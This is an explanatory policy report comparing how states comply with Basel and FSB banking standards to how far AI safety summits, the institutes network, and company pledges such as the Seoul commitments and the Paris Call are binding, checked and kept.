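# What compliance with international financial standards implies for AI safety cooperation

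## The financial standard-setters and their AI counterparts

International financial standards are rules for banks, insurers and markets that national officials agree on in committee. No treaty obliges any state to follow them. The best known set how much capital a bank must have to absorb losses. The committees cannot fine a bank or overrule a government, yet nearly every country with internationally active banks has introduced capital rules modelled on theirs. Governments that want advanced AI to be safe have so far relied largely on similar instruments at the international level: summit declarations, voluntary pledges by companies, and a network of government institutes that test AI models. Whether these can become as influential depends in large part on how the financial standards gained their influence.

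Lawyers use the term soft law for such texts, which are written international standards meant to be followed but creating no legal obligation. Because a state can stop following soft law without breaking any legal promise, officials can usually agree on it faster and revise it more easily than a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it.

### The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board

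The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the international standards for bank capital and liquidity. In 1974 the collapse of Bankhaus Herstatt, a West German bank, disturbed currency and banking markets well beyond Germany. In response, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of industrial countries, set up the Committee at the end of that year to close the gaps between national systems of supervision. Its first standard, the 1975 Concordat, divided responsibility for a bank's foreign offices between the host country and the bank's home jurisdiction, the state where the bank has its seat and which has first authority over it. The Committee has since grown to 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions.

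The Basel Committee's members are central banks and agencies with direct authority over banks. Under its *Charter*, the Committee has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. It relies on its members' commitments to apply the standards at home by the Committee's deadlines and to submit to reviews of how they have done so. Decisions require consensus, so a determined member can hold up a text. Representatives should be senior enough to commit their own institutions, and a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision endorses major decisions. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, hosts the Committee's secretariat in Basel. Most of the secretariat's professional staff are on loan from members.

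The Committee also sorts its own texts into three kinds. It expects members to implement "standards" in full. "Guidelines" add detail to the standards, while "sound practices" mostly describe what supervisors and banks already do, so that others can compare their own practices. All three are soft law, but they carry very different expectations, and the same distinction matters when classifying the texts that the AI bodies produce.

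The Financial Stability Board (FSB) looks for weak points in the global financial system, coordinates the standard-setters (the Basel Committee is one of its members) and monitors whether countries implement what they have agreed. It develops its own standards mainly where no other body covers the subject. Its predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, dates from February 1999, when G7 finance officials wanted to coordinate a growing number of international standards. According to Brookings' *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016), the Forum was the first to bring together representatives of most of the bodies that write those standards. In April 2009, during the global financial crisis, G20 leaders re-established it as the FSB with a broader mandate.

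The Financial Stability Board's decision-making body, the Plenary, also works by consensus. According to the Board's *Organisational Structure and Governance*, 59 of the Plenary's representatives come from 25 jurisdictions, and the rest come from the standard-setters and institutions such as the International Monetary Fund. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators hold the national seats. China, India and Brazil have seats, as do the United States and the large European economies. The secretariat has 40 people.

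The FSB's members have put in writing that their commitments have no legal force. The Charter (Financial Stability Board, 2012) lists commitments including implementing international financial standards and undergoing periodic peer reviews, but under article 23 the document is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Articles of Association*, the statute of the Swiss association through which the FSB operates, is more explicit. Under article 10, the activities that the Charter governs, including any decisions, "shall not be binding", and members can withdraw from an activity at any time if it conflicts with their own legal or policy frameworks.

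### From a Basel text to a bank examiner

The capital ratio is the clearest example of how a text without legal force reaches a bank in several steps. The ratio is a bank's loss-absorbing capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and other holdings with the riskier ones counted more heavily. In the early 1980s, as the Latin American debt crisis began, the Committee's members saw the ratios of the main international banks deteriorating. They also worried that banks in countries with low requirements had an advantage over banks elsewhere. To address both concerns, the Committee drafted a common minimum, which it published for comment in December 1987. The final version, the Basel Capital Accord, was released in July 1988 and called for a ratio of at least 8% by the end of 1992. A bank with risk-weighted assets of $100 billion would need at least $8 billion of capital.

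The Committee must now put a draft standard out for public comment, normally for 90 days, before its members adopt the final text. Adoption does not itself create a legal duty for banks. Each jurisdiction must then put the standard into its own rules. The Federal Reserve and the other federal banking agencies do this through regulations in the United States, while the European Union does it mainly through legislation. Where a jurisdiction cannot copy the text literally, the Committee asks for the closest equivalent in substance and outcome, and any country may be stricter than the minimum. The BIS says that political responsibility for the rules stays with domestic policymakers.

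The bank has to obey the domestic rule. It calculates its capital ratio and reports it to the national supervisor. One of the supervisor's examiners then checks the calculation against the bank's books, assesses whether the risk weights are right and the bank's own models are sound, and can press for more capital where they are not. Other consequences follow from the rule itself. For example, Basel III, the package the Committee agreed after the 2007–09 crisis, added a layer of capital above the minimum, and a bank that uses up part of that layer faces limits on what it may pay out. All of these requirements get their legal force from national law, so an examiner in Ohio enforces American law even where the number in it came from Basel.

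A standard can fail at two points in this chain, adoption and compliance. Adoption means writing the standard into domestic rules. Compliance means behaviour that matches the standard in substance, which also requires banks to report honest figures and examiners to be willing to challenge them. A country can adopt the 8% minimum to the letter and still have banks whose real capital is well below it. Since 2012 a Committee programme has monitored whether members adopt Basel III on time and how closely their rules match it.

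*Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* treats the Committee's standards as a powerful form of informal law that non-member countries have also widely implemented. This adoption beyond the membership makes the financial case attractive to people who work on AI.

### The AI summits and the Network

Governments created the nearest AI counterparts to these bodies within about a year. The United Kingdom hosted the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The governments attending, including China's, signed a declaration on the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In the same month, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test and study advanced AI. They mainly run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model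 can do or tends to do, such as whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or misuse biology.

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced voluntary safety commitments from 16 AI companies and a statement in which governments declared their intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network of institutes there. France hosted the third summit in Paris in February 2025, renamed it the AI Action Summit, and gave more attention to innovation alongside safety.

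The fourth summit took place in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, with delegates from more than 100 countries. It moved further from the series' original subject. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by an AI policy think tank, found no reference to frontier AI in the summit's declaration. The companies' new pledges were milder than those made in Seoul and covered sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. The American delegation explicitly rejected global governance of AI. Switzerland is to host the next summit.

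A summit series whose theme changes with its host is a weak basis for a standard that needs years of steady work. The Basel Committee has met three or four times a year since 1975 and has rewritten its capital rules as it learned from experience. In AI, the network announced in Seoul comes closest to that continuity.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten founding members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement and looked like potential members, but according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the American government confirmed Kenya as the last member instead. China had attended the Bletchley summit but was not a founding member. Every founding member except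 Kenya also has a seat on the FSB, so the Network looks rather like a part of the FSB's membership without China, India and Brazil.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members changed the name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to evolving priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that the United Kingdom would become Network Coordinator. Neither the name nor the membership had changed by July 2026, when the Network met in Seoul. The latest published membership list, in the British AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), has the same ten members. The current name also appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI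 safety and security* (2026), the text of the Paris Call that nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026.

The Network is a technical forum and regulates nobody. The founders' mission statement, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), describes their institutes and offices as "technical organisations". Members meet alongside machine-learning conferences, compare methods and write guidance, including a first best-practice document for outside evaluators. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they had agreed by February 2026 that an evaluation needs a clear objective and that others should in principle be able to repeat it. They had not settled how flexible a template for reporting the results should be. On the Basel Committee's scale, this guidance is closer to sound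 practices than to standards.

The larger difference is in which agencies attend. A member of the Basel Committee can take an agreement home to an agency that writes bank rules or sends in examiners. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office does regulate, but its authority comes from European law and would exist without the Network. If the ten members agreed on a dangerous-capability threshold that no company should cross, most would then have to persuade another part of their government to turn it into a rule and to find someone to enforce it.

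The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has so far taken a light approach to AI. In June 2026 it opened a consultation on *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which sets out twelve practices for banks and other financial firms that use AI. The FSB calls the practices a menu and says it does not intend them to establish an international standard. They concern the use of AI in finance, not the safety of frontier models, but they show that a body experienced in setting standards sometimes chooses not to write one.

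### Four conditions for compliance

Explanations of why states follow financial standards usually rely on four conditions. Shared expertise means the officials who write the standards have similar training, meet often and come to see problems the same way. Through peer review, officials from other countries publish assessments of a member's rules or practice, which makes departures from the standard visible and embarrassing. Market penalties arise when lenders and investors charge a weak-looking bank more or take their money elsewhere. Powerful home jurisdictions, the states with the largest banks and financial markets, can press others to follow the standard by making market access depend on it.

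All four conditions depend on features of banking: standards are addressed to public regulators, the central requirement is a ratio that an examiner can check, the agencies in charge have some independence from ministers, and countries get time to implement (almost four and a half years for the 1988 Accord). For each condition and each of these features, the question is whether AI safety institutes and summit commitments have an equivalent or could acquire one. How useful the comparison is depends first on how far states comply with the financial standards they have adopted.

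## How far states really comply with Basel and FSB standards

States have generally complied well with the Basel capital standards, but compliance is weakest in two major jurisdictions, the European Union and the United States. Much of the evidence comes from the Basel Committee's Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), in which officials from several members compare another member's banking rules with the Basel text and publish a grade.

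### How the Committee grades a member

The 2014 review of the United States illustrates the procedure. According to the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014), the US banking agencies began in September 2013 by filling in a questionnaire about their own rules. A team under Mark Branson, then head of the Swiss supervisor FINMA, took over early in 2014. Its seven technical experts came from China, Japan, four European countries and the European Commission. Separate reviewers, a review board and the full Committee then checked the findings before publication that December.

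The team checks whether the domestic rules contain every provision the standard requires, and whether any differences in substance are large enough to matter. It judges their size by estimating how much each deviation changes the capital ratios that internationally active banks report. The American sample consisted of 15 "core banks", and the agencies under review supplied both the data and the calculations. Where the estimates are inconclusive, the team uses its own judgement, and the country must show that a deviation is harmless. The team gives no credit for rules stricter than the Basel minimum.

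The capital framework and each of its 14 components get one of four grades. A country is "compliant" if it meets all the minimum provisions, and "largely compliant" if it misses only minor ones, with limited effect on financial stability or competition between banks. It is "materially non-compliant" if it misses key provisions, and the lowest grade is "non-compliant". The Basel Committee (2025) has since renamed the third grade "partially non-compliant", which sounds milder, to make the order of the grades clearer.

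All of these grades measure adoption. The reviewers read rules and do not judge whether banks have enough capital, whether they classify bad loans honestly or whether supervisors do their job well. Supervision can also change while the rules stay the same. In August 2026, two of the three federal banking agencies in the United States directed their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). An RCAP grade would not reflect that change, whether it makes American banks safer or less safe.

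### The 2014 verdicts on the EU and the US

The Basel Committee published its reports on the European Union and the United States on 5 December 2014. It had already found Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland compliant. The EU was the first jurisdiction to get an overall grade of materially non-compliant, which prompted the title of *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel.

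Most of the European rules were close to the standard. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) rated eight of the 14 components compliant and four largely compliant. The other two determined the overall grade. One was the internal ratings-based approach, under which a bank uses its own models to estimate how risky its borrowers are. The Committee rated the EU's version materially non-compliant, mainly because of how it treated loans to small businesses, larger companies and governments. The other, on the risks of dealing with derivatives counterparties, got the lowest grade. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against the chance that a derivatives contract loses value because the other party's credit has worsened, but the EU had exempted certain contracts from this "credit valuation adjustment" (CVA) charge.

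The European Commission's *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014) pointed out that the EU applies standards designed for large international banks to all of its 8,000 banks. The United States applied the advanced Basel approaches only to its 15 core banks. The Commission's objection is fair, because the RCAP method does not take this wider coverage into account. But wider coverage does not answer the criticism that the EU's rules were too lenient for the international banks themselves.

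The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014) reported the rating agency's view that correcting the main failings would require the EU to amend its capital requirements regulation, which needs agreement between the European Parliament and national governments. More than ten years later, most of the lenient treatment remains. The Bundesbank's *The EU banking package* notes that legislators left the existing discount on loans to small and medium-sized businesses unchanged when they wrote the final Basel III rules into European law. They also kept the CVA exemption. *CVA exemption in Basel III could save EU banks more than €18bn* had reported a European Banking Authority estimate that EU banks would need €135.1 billion in extra capital under full adoption, and that keeping the exemption would reduce this by €18.2 billion.

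European politicians have defended such choices openly. A European Parliament text on the final package contains a call for adjustments where the international framework does not reflect features specific to the EU economy, and a warning against putting EU banks at a disadvantage to foreign competitors.

Even so, the ECB, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, found that their main capital ratios had risen markedly over a decade. It also rejected the claim that EU requirements are systematically stricter than Basel's. A jurisdiction can depart a long way from the Basel text on particular items while its banks become safer on the Committee's main measure. The same grade could apply to a weak banking system or to a sound one with a few persistent exemptions.

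The United States did better, with an overall grade of largely compliant in the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* (2014). The assessment rated seven of 13 components compliant, four largely compliant and two materially non-compliant.

Both failing components concerned securitisation, the packaging of loans into tradable securities. Congress had banned the use of credit ratings in banking rules after ratings on mortgage securities proved badly wrong in the 2007–09 crisis. The Basel standard for securitisation relied on those ratings, so the American agencies used their own formula. For some of the core banks, it gave materially lower risk-weighted assets than the Basel standard did. The agencies replied that their formula required more capital than Basel's on average, and that the Committee was already revising its standard along similar lines.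 The other failing component was the standardised approach for market risk, the risk of losses on trading positions. There the United States had made a temporary Basel rule for securitisations permanent.

The agencies were right about the direction of the revision. Later that month, the Committee published a new securitisation standard that included a method close to the American formula. The gap narrowed because the Committee brought its standard closer to the American rules. Mainly members with a large say in the drafting can close a gap this way.

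### Final Basel III: dates promised and dates met

The Basel Committee agreed the last part of Basel III in December 2017. Under the earlier rules, banks using their own models could arrive at very low risk weights, which inflated their capital ratios. To limit this, the package set an "output floor" that stops a bank's modelled risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. It also tightened the rules for trading books. Members were to apply the package from January 2022, with the floor rising in stages, but during the pandemic the Committee moved the start to January 2023. None of the five jurisdictions below met that date in full.

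| Jurisdiction | Start of the main rules | What slipped |
|---|---|---|
| China | January 2024 | One year after the common date |
| Japan | March 2024 for most internationally active banks | Over a year after the common date |
| European Union | January 2025 | Trading-book rules moved to January 2026, then January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Planned for January 2027 | First planned for January 2025 and postponed three times |
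| United States | First proposed for July 2025 | The date passed without a final rule |

The American agencies published their proposal in July 2023. It would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks considerably, and the banks campaigned against it, including through television advertising. The agencies never finalised it, and in March 2026, under new leadership, they published a softer replacement for comment.

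The American delay led Britain and the European Union to delay too. British regulators postponed their own start to 2027, citing uncertainty about what the United States would do. The European Commission gave a similar reason when it postponed the trading-book rules for a second time. According to JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026*, it considered the extra year necessary to keep in step with other major jurisdictions and protect European banks' position in trading. In August 2026, the European Banking Authority was still issuing guidance to help banks prepare for those rules, according to HSF Kramer's *Daily FSR update 3 August 2026* (2026).

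A common deadline works well when each state expects the others to meet it. Once a state with a large market misses it, the others can say they are delaying to be fair to their own banks.

The Basel Committee (2025) reported in October 2025 that the revised credit risk and operational risk standards and the output floor were in effect in around 80% of member jurisdictions. That figure counts a small banking system the same as the American one, and it measures only whether rules are in force. The Basel Committee's *RCAP on timeliness* (2025), the dashboard that tracks the dates, relies on information from members, and the Committee assesses the content of the rules later. In December 2025, for example, the United Kingdom was assessed on two older standards, on stable funding and on large exposures to single borrowers. Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee publishes assessment reports on the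 implementation of its global standards* (2025) reports that it was largely compliant with both.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The Basel standards are meant for "internationally active" banks, and each country decides which of its banks qualify. A country can therefore keep a good compliance grade while exempting banks whose failure would do serious damage. In 2014 the United States set the threshold at $250 billion of total assets or $10 billion of foreign exposures. The 15 banks above it had about three quarters of the country's banking assets and nearly all of its banks' foreign exposures, so the threshold looked reasonable from an international point of view.

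Congress passed a law in 2018 that relaxed post-crisis rules for mid-sized banks, and in October 2019 the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators put much of it into effect. They sorted large banks into four categories, with lighter requirements for smaller and simpler banks. Many banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets no longer had to meet the liquidity coverage ratio, a Basel standard that requires banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals.

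Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies and their investors, was in this lightest category. Its assets had grown from about $71 billion in 2019 to more than $200 billion. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and it had invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and the authorities closed the bank the next day. Its parent company had reported a main capital ratio of about 12% at the end of 2022, well above the minimum.

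The Federal Reserve's own April 2023 review estimated that, under the earlier rules, Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. It would have had to sell bonds or raise money sooner, and its supervisors could have acted on the breach. American rules also let banks of its size exclude unrealised losses on available-for-sale bonds when calculating their capital, although Basel III counts them.

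It is less clear that full Basel rules would have saved the bank. Most of its losses were on bonds classified as held to maturity, and Basel III does not deduct those losses from capital either. Basel's liquidity ratio is designed for 30 days of withdrawals and offers limited protection when a fifth or more of deposits leave in a day. Supervision also failed. The Federal Reserve's review found 31 open supervisory warnings at the bank, about three times the average for its peers, and examiners had been slow to force changes. There is still disagreement over how much the 2019 decisions are to blame. Appel (2026) argues in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed* that the Federal Reserve board's decisions allowed the conditions for the failure to arise.

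A compliance grade depends on which banks the reviewers cover. The 2014 reviewers measured deviations by their effect on the largest international banks, so easing the rules only for mid-sized banks would hardly have changed their figures. Yet the failure of one mid-sized bank led the government to guarantee all its deposits and the Federal Reserve to open an emergency lending programme. AI rules that apply only above a certain size of company or model would leave a similar gap if a developer below the threshold could cause serious harm.

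### What statistical studies can show

Compliance grades show how closely a state's rules match a standard, but not whether the standard caused the match. The state may have wanted such rules anyway. To isolate the standard's influence, a researcher would need to know what the state would have done without it.

*Compliance and International Soft Law* (Daniel Ho, 2002), an early study, compared countries' implementation of the 1988 Basel Accord and looked for characteristics that might explain the differences. Such a study can show which kinds of country are more likely to implement the Accord. It is harder to tell whether they did so because of the Accord or because they already had reasons for stricter bank regulation, such as a recent crisis or banks that wanted to expand abroad. The results also depend on how implementation is recorded, and official surveys mostly record what the rules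 contain.

States that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that these states were less likely than others to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein concluded in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that much of the difference came from which states had accepted the article, because the Fund encouraged states to accept it once they were already in a position to comply.

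The problem is worse for the Basel Committee because its members write the standards they later meet, and can block or soften a provision that would be too burdensome at home. High compliance may then mean only that the standards require little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued more generally in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply well with agreements that require only small changes from what they would have done alone.

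Compliance is stronger evidence that a standard had some influence when the member had previously resisted or neglected the provision. In November 2014, while the Basel Committee was still assessing the United States, US agencies proposed amendments to fill gaps that the reviewers had found in the rules for banks' internal models. The Committee extended its cut-off date to count them, and its report says that the grade for that component would otherwise have been worse. Given the timing, the review probably prompted the change, but this was a change in the rules' wording, and the agencies said their examiners were already applying several of the missing requirements. The EU, by contrast, kept its discount for small-business loans despite a published failing grade and a decade in which to act on it.

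Studies that examine whether regulators and firms follow standards in practice usually find less compliance than formal adoption suggests. In *Governing Finance* (2008), Andrew Walter examined Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. Their governments had adopted many international standards, but in some areas regulators tolerated banks and companies that did not follow them. Walter called this "mock compliance" and expected it where compliance was expensive for private firms and outsiders could not easily tell whether they complied. Case studies like these cannot provide an average effect across countries, but they do cover behaviour, which the cross-country datasets mostly miss.

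### Which standards last

The FSB tracks implementation more widely, because its reforms also cover derivatives, investment funds and the closure of failing banks. In 2025 the G20 asked it to review fifteen years of implementation. Randal Quarles, a former head of the FSB, chairs the review. He was also the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision when the Fed eased the rules for mid-sized banks in 2019. The FSB's interim report, *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), describes a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation" in recent years.

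States have gone furthest with the derivatives reforms. After the 2007–09 crisis the G20 agreed to move standard derivatives contracts into clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect collateral from both. The FSB considers these reforms largely complete, with gaps only in jurisdictions that account for a small share of trading. Even here, authorities have done better at getting trades cleared than at using the data firms must now report. Headline bank capital has also held up well, with risk-based capital ratios still rising in late 2024, according to the Basel Committee's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 31 December 2024* (2025). In both areas a small number of large firms do most of the business, and outsiders can check whether they meet the standard.

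Countries comply less with standards that require powers or money they won't need until a crisis. Since the 2008 financial crisis, countries have agreed that a large bank should be able to fail without a taxpayer bailout. This requires a public fund or credit line to keep the bank running briefly while the authorities restructure it. Many countries have the necessary law but lack some of the funding. In October 2026 an FSB peer review, summarised in the FSB's *Reports to the G20*, concluded that more work was needed before this option would be credible for large banks. In *Q&A*, an interview with the FSB's John Schindler, Wood (2026) lists China and the EU among the jurisdictions with a failing grade. Rules for money market funds and other investment funds that promise quick withdrawals are also uneven, even though such funds needed central bank support in March 2020.

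The standards that states weaken when domestic politics changes tend to be those that impose costs on an organised group at home. European legislators protected lending to small businesses. The US Congress loosened rules for regional banks a decade after the financial crisis, and large American banks fought the final part of Basel III until US agencies rewrote it. In each case the jurisdiction remained a member in good standing, attended the meetings and kept most of the standard. Because these jurisdictions had the most weight in the Basel Committee, the other members could do little to reverse the changes. In its second report, in October 2026, the FSB looked for improvements in how it develops policy before members are asked to implement it.

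## Who is bound: regulators in finance, companies in AI

Officials agree to Basel standards, but banks have to find the capital the standards require. In AI, the best-known safety pledges come from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability, and these companies also bear the burden of keeping them.

A bank that wants a lower minimum capital ratio has to persuade someone else to change it, while an AI developer can usually rewrite its own safety pledge. Bank regulators do sometimes soften a rule under pressure, as the American agencies did with the last part of Basel III. The table compares the bank capital rules with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies signed at the Seoul summit.

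| Step | Bank capital | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Making the promise | Central banks and supervisors | Companies |
| Setting the limit | The Basel Committee agrees a minimum and domestic rules make it binding | Each company sets thresholds for its own models |
| Checking | The supervisor's examiners | The company, using outside evaluations "as appropriate" |
| Changing the limit | Regulators or legislators | The company, which should publish its reasons |
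| Consequence of a breach | Limits on payouts, orders from the supervisor, ultimately closure | None specified |

Finance relies on self-assessment too, since large banks may use their own models to work out how risky their loans are. But a supervisor has to approve such a model before the bank can use it for its capital ratio. No official has that power over the thresholds companies set under the Seoul commitments.

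### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024 but made no promises of their own in them. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. Four more signed later.

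Each company committed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's own rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. It should state the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, how the company chose them, and what it will do if a model reaches one. The companies also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

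The surrounding wording gives companies a lot of freedom. They should take advice on their thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They may go ahead with a model if "they assess" that the remaining risk is acceptable, so each developer judges whether it has crossed its own threshold. They can omit commercially sensitive details from their public reports where disclosure would do disproportionate harm. Their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided the companies explain the changes publicly.

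Allowing changes is reasonable, since a threshold chosen in 2024 could be badly wrong for the models of 2026. But a developer only has to publish an explanation to make a change, whereas the Basel Committee needs consensus and a public consultation to change a standard.

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by late 2025. The eight that had not included all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study by the French nonprofit SaferAI, lists six of the eight: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are probably IBM and Samsung, which signed in Seoul but appear in neither of the study's lists.

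The promise to publish a framework is the easiest of the Seoul commitments to check, and two in five signatories did not keep it. Four large developers had agreed earlier, at the Bletchley summit, to open their models to testing before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had reportedly not given the British institute that access (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

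### The Paris Call

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 has both governments and companies as signatories. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace, and many leaders and executives joined by video.

The official lists of signatories differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies and four civil society organisations, and notes that others can still join. The Government of the Netherlands' list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. Both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and the smaller developers Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face and Synthesia. Google, Meta, the United States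 and China did not sign.

The versions also differ slightly in that the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include verification among the areas that need immediate results, while the Canadian version does not.

Some of the promises are fairly firm. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". Governments "commit" to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels. All signatories "agree" to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

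Other passages use weaker verbs. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards and "recognize" the importance of continuous risk management and real-time monitoring. Governments "recognize" a need for laws that settle who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage across borders. Signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting of serious incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperating on them would help. It would be hard to show that anyone had broken one of these undertakings.

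A commitment with a firm verb can also have a loose condition. Developers commit to support independent evaluation of their models, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices and arrangements. A company that currently gives outside evaluators little access could keep that access limited and still claim to meet the commitment.

One passage comes close to the banking model. Signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that the competent national authorities have established or recognised, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation by third parties. A public body would therefore write or approve the standard and check that companies follow it. How much this commitment adds depends on which standards exist. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are based in the United States, where Congress has not yet passed a law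 on the safety of frontier models.

The French AI safety group CeSIA criticised the Paris Call for lacking any means of enforcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, also noted that it sets no shared risk limits. The criticism is fair, since the text contains no threshold that a model must not cross and no penalty for a signatory that ignores it. CeSIA's recruitment post *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* compares AI with the years before the financial crisis, when known weaknesses went uncorrected and lobbying determined which activities the rules covered. CeSIA wants binding commitments, statutory disclosure and evaluations that do not depend on the companies' goodwill.

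In September 2026, seven weeks before the Paris Call, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Paris Call cites that appeal as groundwork but does not make testing mandatory. France got three of the most important American companies to sign in return for the softer wording.

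### How companies score against their pledges

Researchers have examined company pledges by looking for evidence of what companies did, grading their frameworks, and tracking how the frameworks change.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach. It uses 30 yes-or-no questions to score sixteen companies on the eight voluntary commitments they made to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024. One question, for example, is whether a company had outsiders probe its models for dangerous behaviour. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%.

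The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. They averaged 17%, and 11 scored zero. A company that scored zero may have kept its promise, because most of the commitments did not require publication and security teams have good reasons to keep their methods private. Apple had also signed only five months before the cut-off, and some signatories develop few models of their own. Still, the White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues point out that outsiders could not tell whether companies had changed their behaviour or were already doing what they promised. The same problem makes it hard to measure the effect of the Basel standards.

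Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve published safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and Cohere, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. Low scores were to be expected because the benchmark is deliberately demanding and the industry is young. But a framework combining the best provisions from all twelve would have scored 54%, which suggests that most of the companies could do much better by adopting provisions from one another's frameworks.

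Ten of the twelve frameworks earned at least half marks for explaining how the company decides whether to release a model. The frameworks were much weaker on what an outside examiner would need. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it was willing to accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Several measured risk relative to what competitors' models could already do, so one company's dangerous release could make the next one acceptable.

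The study graded what the frameworks contain, which may differ from what the companies do, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. In one of the study's examples, xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on tests of cyberattack capability, and the final framework, published in August, no longer included them.

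Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' frameworks. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' accounts of the revisions failed to identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if vague mentions count. The accounts omitted weakenings more often than improvements. In nine cases, companies changed the text of a file but kept the same web address or version label.

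The exact figures deserve some caution because an AI system did most of the initial classification, no second person coded the changes independently, and any commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counted as weakened. Still, this description would have to be very inaccurate for the frameworks to resemble a stable standard. Someone checking a developer's promises may first have to find out what they were at the time, whereas a bank examiner knows which version of the capital rules applies on a given date.

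### Anthropic's pause pledge and OpenAI's shelved model

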